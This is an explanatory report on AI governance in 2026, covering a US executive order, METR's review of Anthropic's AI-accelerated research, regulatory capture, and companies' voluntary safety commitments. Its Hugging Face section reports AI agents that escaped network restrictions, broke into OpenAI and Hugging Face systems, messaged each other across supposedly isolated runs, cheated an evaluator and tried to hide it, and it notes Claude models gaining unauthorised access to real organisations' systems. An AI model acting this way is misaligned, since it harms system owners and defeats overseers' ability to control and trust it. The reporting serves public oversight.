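On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which aimed to make early access in the United States more regular. The Federal Register published it on 5 June as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump had been due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but pulled out hours beforehand, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. BGR describes the final order as a scaled-back version of that draft, whereas Lennett (2026),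 in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two nearly identical.

President Trump's executive order on AI models directs federal agencies to create classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". They must also design a voluntary scheme for developers. According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a developer could ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get it early.

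The government would have access to the model for up to 30 days before release. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) describes this as the broader release, while Taft describes it as the earlier release to the trusted partners. Either way, 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could offer a week, or no access at all, without breaking any rule. NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026) quotes a condition that access be subject to protections, including for confidentiality and intellectual property.

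The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. The White House went further and said it was not conducting "AI model oversight", according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. The scheme could still give officials useful warning of a model that is unusually good at hacking. But models qualify based on their cyber abilities, so the scheme might not cover one that is dangerous only in another way, for example because it could help make a biological weapon. Because the tests are classified, the public will not be able to see how officials reached their decisions.

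### METR at Anthropic

Outsiders got their fullest look inside a developer in autumn 2026, when METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR put the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff into the company and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. It saw data including training compute, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

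METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

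Access to unreleased models changed the assessment of how fast AI is progressing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He thinks that argument fails when the internal models are included.

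Readers cannot check most of METR's case. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material was "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

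Developers have a serious reason to redact detailed accounts of how AI speeds up research, because these could help rivals do the same, and some of them may be less careful. Unfortunately, this also means that the more alarming the evidence is, the stronger the case for hiding it. METR had at least negotiated the right to tell readers that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. Redactions do not always matter this much. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it left out some details and longer extracts from the model's reasoning, but METR's Lucas Sato wrote that none of this affected its conclusions.

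METR also compared Anthropic's public and private statements. The published version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

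In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also judged that the public report had understated how much AI was accelerating progress. The published sentence was literally consistent with the central estimate, but someone who read only the public version could not have known how close the company thought it was, or how unsure it was. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

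In an earlier disagreement, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion about automated research. Among other things, METR objected to the sample size, questions and framing of a survey on how people used the model. In this case, an outsider could find fault with the reasoning without discovering any hidden facts.

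In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators permanent access on a par with employees, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). *Who Can Say No?*, the paper that recounts these promises, observes that at most developers an outsider can ask questions, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. Employee-level access would not change that, and it would not have let METR publish the evidence that Anthropic removed. A legislature could obtain that evidence by demanding the unredacted report, and Mowshowitz urges Congress to subpoena the company.

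### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got around restrictions on their network access. They broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No person directed the individual steps. The agents also exchanged messages between test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, and they cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.

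Some OpenAI engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. A legal deadline for reporting incidents, such as California's 15 days, does little good until someone at the company realises there is something to report.

The public learned of OpenAI's role when the company confirmed it in July. Hugging Face could examine its own systems, but OpenAI held the records of what the agents had done and written before reaching those systems. On 28 July METR listed the questions an outside investigation of such an incident should answer and the access it might need. It then did its own brief investigation at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on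 an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

Governments and international bodies took up the incident later. On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up, published a brief warning that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable ones. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September, more than four months after the engineers first noticed something odd. Lawsuits may make more information public, as they did with the tobacco companies' files.

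OpenAI's disclosure also prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of its own models' tests. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of real organisations. Anthropic had held the transcripts all along, and no outsider could have searched them without its permission.

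## How do companies influence rules that public bodies write?

A government that writes its own AI safety rules still gets much of its information from developers. It also hears from their lobbyists and reads research they helped fund. Some of this improves the rules, because officials need to know what is technically possible, but it also gives companies many chances to shape the rules in their favor.

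### What counts as capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation shifts away from serving the public interest and towards serving the regulated industry. People usually trace the idea to "The Theory of Economic Regulation", a 1971 article in which the economist George Stigler argued that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. A government can forbid, compel, tax and subsidise, so every industry has a reason to try to influence it. In the classic version of the theory, established companies welcome strict rules because newcomers cannot afford to comply. Critics who accuse the leading AI laboratories of forming a cartel use similar reasoning.

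Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. He also accepted that governments sometimes impose regulation on an unwilling industry. Fifty years later, ProMarket published a reassessment that was largely admiring but listed his most famous line first among the article's weaknesses, as overstated.

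A rule that suits an industry is not by itself proof that the industry has captured the regulator. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, take this warning from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. Suppose developers ask for more time to report incidents and an agency agrees. The agency may have given in to pressure, or engineers may need the time to work out what happened.

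In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues count a policy as the result of regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence brought it about through an identifiable channel. This definition excludes bad rules that officials wrote without industry's help and good rules that industry successfully lobbied for.

The definition is sensible but hard to apply, because people disagree about what the public interest requires. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 goals, including innovation, privacy and community empowerment. Only preventing harm came up in nearly every interview.

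### Winning by sending too much

Companies can gain by sending an agency too much information as well as by withholding it. US agencies generally publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone, and must consider those comments before issuing the final version. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argues that this procedure has an unintended weakness because the law does not limit how much participants can submit and gives them little reason to be brief.

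A well-funded company can influence a rule by wearing out its opponents. It can send the agency letters, studies and formal comments, ask for meetings, and then petition the agency to reconsider. As the issues become more numerous and technical, public interest groups run out of time, money and expertise. They also struggle to explain an obscure technical dispute to their donors or the press. When they drop out, the agency loses the critics who would have told it which submissions to ignore.

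Wagner calls this "information capture". It can happen when officials are determined to resist, and even when no company is trying to manipulate them, whereas older theories depend on officials sympathising with the industry. Her main examples are pollution and toxic chemical rules at the Environmental Protection Agency, but she expects the same problem wherever technical issues dominate.

Wagner proposes remedies to restore balance among the participants. Courts could defer more to an agency when a wide range of groups had participated vigorously in making the rule. Agencies could consult citizen and scientific panels, or let experts draft early ideas away from lobbyists and the threat of lawsuits. They could also set the dominant companies against each other, as happened when S.C. Johnson broke with other companies over CFCs.

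Only one person interviewed by Wei and colleagues brought up the overload known as information capture, pointing to the many companies that had commented on a federal framework for managing AI risks. Frontier AI still seems prone to it, since few groups outside the industry can assess a technical claim about a large model.

### What policy experts reported

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics or researchers, and people at ten civil society organisations (six in the United States, three in the EU and one in Britain). One interview was with a group. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

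They showed the interviewees a list of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most in AI. These came up most often:

| Channel | How it works | Interviews (of 17) | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies shape which problems officials consider and how they approach them | 15 | Involve other groups before officials draft a text |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby, hold private meetings and speak at hearings | 13 | Disclosure of contacts; stronger civil society groups |
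| Academic capture | Companies fund or promote researchers, who then influence officials | 10 | Independent funding; more access to computing power and data |
| Information management | Companies withhold facts or release them selectively | 9 | Reporting duties that let officials check companies' claims |
| Status | Officials defer to executives and engineers they admire | 7 | No targeted remedy; more diverse policymakers might help |
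| Media capture | Companies influence journalists, for example through sponsored content | 7 | Disclosure; stronger civil society groups |

Agenda-setting is the most relevant to who writes the rules, because a company that publishes its own safety policy can set the terms for later legislation. One think-tank executive said announcements such as Anthropic's safety framework and the 2023 White House commitments "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues add that agenda-setting by companies is not always harmful.

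Companies can also steer a debate into technical detail. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military over its own statistics, which it knows better and can produce more easily. Officials need technical detail to write a workable rule, but disputes over matters such as which test to use can draw attention away from how much risk the public should accept.

Hiring is one of the easier channels of influence to document. The top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. This may show that a good contact helps a company gain access, but not that any policy changed.

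Most interviewees worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none, rather than to the strict rules against newcomers that the classic theory predicts. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One reasoned that developers had not yet commercialised their products, which is no longer true. The other thought a legal barrier was hardly needed, because training runs costing a billion dollars already keep newcomers out.

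Most interviewees did not think US AI policy had been captured. The study is better evidence about how companies seek influence than about how far they succeed. The interviewees were not a random sample, and the list they saw may have prompted their answers. Agenda-setting received 15 mentions, but the number of mentions does not measure how powerful a form of influence is.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), mapped industry influence on AI policy and found 27 patterns of "corporate capture" in news articles from around the time of large AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. Officials can use this larger list of tactics to know what to watch for, but it has the same limit. To establish capture in the sense Wei and colleagues use, someone would still have to connect a tactic to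 a policy that harmed the public.

The broadest remedy Wei and colleagues suggest in their interview study is to give government and civil society more technical expertise of their own. They also suggest watchdogs, independent reviews of rules and stricter checks on conflicts of interest. Each of these remedies has drawbacks. Limiting moves between government and industry may make it harder for agencies to hire people who understand the technology, and wider consultation can slow down a rule. Most interviewees doubted that disclosure alone would do much to curb industry influence.

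### What companies put in writing

Written comments on proposed rules are among the few forms of influence that outsiders can measure. Tran and colleagues, at the University of Washington, examined 40 federal dockets on AI from ten agencies. A docket is the public file on a proposed rule or a request for information. They chose dockets that had led to an official response, such as guidance or a report. They removed very short comments, near-copies from mass campaigns and supplementary attachments, which left 2,664 comments, 709 of them from businesses.

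A language model extracted the sources that each comment cited. An AI tool then looked up the organisations and assigned them official industry codes. The researchers used these codes to separate businesses, trade associations and coalitions, civil society organisations, universities and government bodies. Individuals formed a sixth group. The tool was right in 84 of 100 test cases.

The researchers sorted the cited sources into research articles, legal sources, government resources and websites. They used simple rules to classify most of them and had another language model search the web for the rest. They kept the answers it gave with high confidence, about half, and classified the others by hand. They checked 623 of the answers they had kept, and 620 were correct.

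Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation:

| Commenter | Citations compared with a business comment of the same length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 times as many | 1.74–3.32 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 times | 1.83–2.95 |
| Government body | 2.15 times | 1.29–3.59 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 times | 1.33–2.08 |
| Individual | 0.62 times | 0.48–0.79 |

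The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. They also see a conflict between industry's calls for "evidence-based" AI policy and how little evidence companies submit.

The division between industry and other commenters is less clear than the table suggests. Trade associations often represent companies, and they cited more than three times as many legal sources as businesses did, so companies may leave the legal citations to their associations. Other groups also cited their own work, as businesses did. Just 38 commenters made 55% of all citations to their own organisation's work: 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

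Tran and colleagues describe civil society organisations as "honest brokers", who widen the range of options, and businesses as "issue advocates", who argue for a particular one. Citation counts are not enough to support this distinction, because an advocacy group can cite many sources that all support its position. The study did not examine which policies a comment favoured, how it used its sources, or what was on the cited websites, which could be anything from a technical report to a company blog.

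The results do not refute Wagner either, because her argument is about the total volume of material, whereas these estimates compare comments of equal length and leave out attachments. A company could cite very little and still overwhelm an agency with technical claims that nobody else can check.

The study does not cover what companies tell officials in private. It also cannot show whether comments changed any rules, since many of the dockets have not led to a regulation. Research on other fields is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others that found businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

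### Lobbying on two AI bills

Lobbying on AI grew quickly after ChatGPT appeared. The advocacy group Public Citizen, cited by Wei and colleagues, found that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023 and that industry had hired 85% of them. In Brussels, 77% of the AI meetings that senior European Commission officials registered that year were with industry. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) reports that the number of companies lobbying on AI more than doubled between 2022 and 2024. Companies also try to win over the public. The trade association TechNet spent $25 million on advertisements about beneficial uses of AI.

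Company responses to California's 2024 AI bill, SB 1047, show what companies ask for. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, describes the bill in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* as a set of basic documentation and review duties for the largest companies and a narrow class of advanced models. Large parts of the technology industry opposed it. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, wanted exceptions for open-source models throughout the bill. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the immaturity of AI testing was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early."

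Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, saying that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress had argued against the bill on similar grounds. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes academics who take a similar view of AI policy in general, so companies are not alone in demanding evidence. The companies that opposed the bill got the outcome they wanted, but calling the veto capture would require showing that the bill served the public and that their lobbying caused the veto.

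In the EU, the final text matches a particular request more closely. In 2021 Google asked lawmakers to make clear that the AI Act did not cover open-source software. The final Act exempts free and open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency duties. Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral, also lobbied for a provision that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements.

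Even here, the match does not prove capture, because open models are useful to researchers and small companies as well as to Google and Mistral, and a legislature might have exempted them anyway. The definition of open source still matters because companies disagree about it. Yew and Judge point out that Meta calls its Llama models open source, although others dispute the label. A company that can choose its own definition may get the exemption without offering the openness that justified it.

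### Safety research as a reason to wait

Amodei's argument about immature testing is an example of a pattern that Yew and Judge call "anti-regulatory AI". They argue that companies can use safety techniques to direct officials' attention away from binding law and towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. They stress that the techniques may still work as protection even when companies also use them this way.

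Companies express more confidence in testing in their own safety frameworks than in their responses to proposed laws. In the frameworks, they promise to add safeguards when tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. OpenAI has described such tests as "science-backed", and Anthropic has said that they give "strong evidence" of what a model can do. But when legislators propose binding rules, companies reply that the science is "nascent", which gives government a reason to fund more research and leave the companies' promises in place for now.

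Yew and Judge think public and academic institutions can unintentionally strengthen this argument. Britain's AI Security Institute has often not published its test results or what companies did about them. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI help pay for the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to independent researchers. Outside involvement makes the tests look more authoritative, even if the public learns little from it.

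The companies can reasonably reply that a test may be reliable enough to justify caution by a developer but not to justify a fine, and that a statute that fixed the wrong test could be hard to change. But uncertainty about the tests also weakens the case for relying on voluntary frameworks, since they use the same tests.

Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what a company may do from rules that make it document and report what it does. A legislature without evidence of harm has a weak case for strict limits on models but a strong case for reporting rules, which would produce that evidence. They list 15 policy goals for producing evidence and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States could all do more to meet them.

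Casper and colleagues also doubt that the existing evidence is neutral. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a full account of what had gone wrong. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues cite earlier research that found most of the computer science academics it examined had worked for a big technology company or received money from one.

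Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence with the tactics that delayed action on tobacco, acid rain and climate change. One article they criticize is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, written by seventeen researchers. The article did not disclose that five of them had ties to AI businesses, one as Meta's vice president for AI research and the others as company co-founders. A later note said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them. Readers should have known about these ties, but the ties do not make the article's argument wrong. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as part of one group.

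### Other interests can capture an agency too

Ball argues that AI companies could capture even the strong public regulator that people who distrust industry-written rules often want. This could happen without corruption, because officials who deal with the same companies every day and depend on them for technical knowledge find it hard not to defer to them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that legislators who hurry to protect the public may make capture more likely, because they turn to the dominant companies for expertise.

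Ball is at least as worried about pressure from groups outside the AI industry. AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers, bankers and media companies, which are some of the most powerful interests in US politics. A single AI regulator would give all of them one place to apply pressure. For example, a profession might demand that one of its licensed members review any AI output that competes with its work. Such a rule might protect patients or legal clients, or it might mainly protect the profession's fees. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle these conflicts openly instead of passing them to a supposedly technical agency.

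This is a good argument for giving a safety regulator a narrow remit. An agency that deals only with, say, AI help with biological weapons or the theft of model weights has less to offer a lawyers' association than one that oversees every use of AI. It is a weaker argument for moving the work to private bodies, as Ball proposes. He hopes competition between them would limit capture, but if developers chose and paid their own regulators, those regulators could compete by being lenient. Yew and Judge see a similar danger in industry-backed testing and compare it to the credit rating agencies, which earned their money from the banks whose bonds they rated. Ball's plan includes government supervision and safeguards against such a race to the bottom, so its success would still depend on public officials who can recognise when a private regulator has become too lenient with its customers.

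## Have AI companies kept the safety promises they wrote themselves?

Since July 2023, AI developers who want to write their own rules have signed joint commitments with governments and published their own safety frameworks. Breaking the joint commitments carries no legal penalty, so the companies' record of keeping them gives some idea of what they do when only their reputation is at stake.

### The White House commitments of 2023

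In July 2023 the Biden White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to have employees and outsiders probe their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect model weights, and reward people who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, report on their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

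The text was three pages long, and parts of it were very vague. In one passage, companies committed "generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting children. The White House did not set up a system to monitor what companies did.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the most thorough check two years later, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that kept the original wording. For example, they divided the promise to protect model weights into three indicators covering cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can reach the weights. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, agreed on 76% of the scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors. The scores reflect only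 what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

| Company | Share of indicators met | Signed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | July 2023 |
| Anthropic | 80% | July 2023 |
| Google | 77% | July 2023 |
| Microsoft | 73% | July 2023 |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% each | July 2023 |
| IBM | 53% | September 2023 |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% each | September 2023 |
| Cohere | 43% | September 2023 |
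| Adobe | 37% or 50% | September 2023 |
| Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% each | September 2023 |
| Inflection | 37% | July 2023 |
| Apple | 13% | July 2024 |

The average was 53%. (The paper gives Adobe 37%, but its averages add up only if Adobe scored 50%.)

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero, and only Anthropic described a programme against insider threats. They did next worst on rewarding people who report flaws, averaging 34%, with half the companies scoring zero. The low score on rewards is harder to excuse, because a reward scheme works only if people know about it, whereas a company may have good reason to keep its defences secret.

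The best result, 92% for labelling AI-generated sound and images, is inflated because companies that make neither automatically got full marks. The eight that make one or both averaged 84%, which is still higher than the result for any other commitment.

Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the body now called CAISI. They were also the only two to test for all the dangers the commitments listed. No company met the indicator for helping citizens understand the technology.

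### What a score of zero means

A company could score zero in this study without breaking a promise. Companies agreed to publish evidence of what they did only in the commitment on public reporting, so one that guarded its model weights well but published nothing about it would still score zero. Some promises also didn't suit every signatory, since several hardly develop models and have few weights to protect.

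A company can, however, earn a point easily. Meta got one for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step, even where a company's other conduct worked against it, because the text contained no better standard.

The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything, because they lack a baseline of what each company did beforehand. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%, but the members may have been doing much of what they promised before they signed. The study suggests that companies should publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did about each part of it and whether they would have done it anyway.

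An earlier check used different evidence and found a similar pattern. On the first anniversary of the commitments, MIT Technology Review asked the original seven signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. The magazine found progress on testing models by attacking them and on labelling content, but less on sharing information and reporting publicly.

### Who published a framework after Seoul?

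The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were easier to check. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would state which risks the company considered intolerable. The company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

At least eight of the twenty companies that signed at Seoul still had no published framework in November 2025, nine months after the deadline. Only twelve companies had published one by then, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), which summarises an international scientific report on AI safety. METR's count is the same. Some of those twelve may not have signed at Seoul, in which case more than eight signatories had no framework.

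The companies that fell short include France's Mistral and China's Z.ai, which signed under its former name, Zhipu AI. In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute still urged both to publish a full framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba had none either, but they had not promised one.

It is much harder to check whether companies follow the frameworks they have published. According to the Australian summary, implementation is mixed and difficult to verify from outside, and the institute's reviewers found gaps in the documents themselves. xAI had no procedure linking a breach of a risk threshold to the decision whether to release a model. OpenAI's leaders could override the company's own Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear who could stop a release without the agreement of senior executives. A company could therefore publish its framework on time, as promised, and remain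 free to release a model that its own tests had flagged as dangerous.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic made the most demanding promise in any framework when it committed, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause training more powerful models if it did not yet have the safeguards they would need. Anthropic wrote this promise itself, and could have lost its place among the leading developers by keeping it.

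Anthropic dropped the unconditional pause in version 3.0 of the policy, published in February 2026. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Some of the strictest safeguards are now in the second group. Anthropic also added a public roadmap of its safety goals, regular reports on the risks of its models, and outside review of some of those reports.

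Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if a careful developer stops while its competitors continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change. The institute's reviewers described the retreat from such promises as a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

By the institute's account, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or cancelled promises to pause on their own, and some of the four now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a joint pause, but it would require several well-funded developers, including some in the United States and China, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. Neither company has offered to go first, and the proposals do not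 define what would start or end a pause.

Anthropic's argument is partly persuasive. A pause by one of several closely matched companies might delay dangerous models by only a few months, and it would weaken the company that paused. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise. Falling behind them became a serious concern only once it might actually have to pause. If Anthropic is right that no company can stop alone without losing too much ground, a promise to do so was never going to be reliable, and only an agreement or law that also covers its rivals could replace it.

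In effect, Anthropic replaced a promise about what it would do with one about what it would disclose. The new reports have some value, since METR used them to challenge the company's conclusions twice in 2026. But METR could only object, whereas the old policy would have halted training if Anthropic had followed it.

### How the Future of Life Institute grades companies

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, has graded developers since 2024. For the summer 2026 edition of its index, it collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence came from published documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

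| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Safety framework | Planning for existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

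Since the previous edition, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C.

The grades reflect the institute's priorities as well as the companies' conduct. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the institute organised. Another is whether it answered the institute's survey. Reviewers could weigh the evidence as they saw fit, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed. They judged companies against an absolute standard of safety, and considered some matters, such as military work, that were never part of a safety promise.

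A C+ therefore does not mean that Anthropic kept about two-thirds of its promises. The index is more useful for its record of how particular policies have changed, because readers can check that record against the companies' own documents. According to that record, several companies made their frameworks more detailed during the same period in which they withdrew the promise to pause.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

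On 29 September 2026, two months after OpenAI confirmed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The accord is called both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

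*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had the idea for the accord. It grew out of a conversation with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg then sent a draft to the other executives. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and administration officials helped shape the text, according to two Politico sources cited in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Meta opposes government review of models before release, so one of the companies with most to lose from a strict rule wrote the first draft of the alternative. Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed the accord, but did not sign it.

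The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed some on 3 December with the administration's AI task force, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Robust internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) | A roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
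| An internal team with the authority to oversee safety, for example to make sure that models do not hack other systems | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| A committee of the board to evaluate the auditors' reports | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

These promises are better than most from 2023 because each has a date and a visible result. But the dates are mostly for setting things up, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. According to IT Home's report on the December meeting (2026), the companies and officials had not yet fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor, so even an auditor hired on time might not know what to audit.

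The companies will choose their own auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that the accord needs rules for auditors too, partly so that careless firms cannot undercut careful ones. The auditor has a business interest in such rules, but the worry is reasonable.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Asked about oversight, Trump replied that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they were so complex. This is the usual argument for self-regulation, but it is hard to reconcile with an accord that relies on outside auditors. He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort. LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is unknown what will happen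 to a company that misses a deadline.

A broken public promise can have legal consequences even without an enforcement clause, because the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the commission.

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that some of the signatories were already doing part of what the accord calls for, or had promised to. Anthropic's framework already provided for outside audits. The accord could change more at xAI, where the Future of Life Institute had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. At OpenAI, its effect depends largely on how much power the internal team gets. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported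 that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face incident.

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord leaves room for both views, since it allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" later.

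### Paris and Dumfries House

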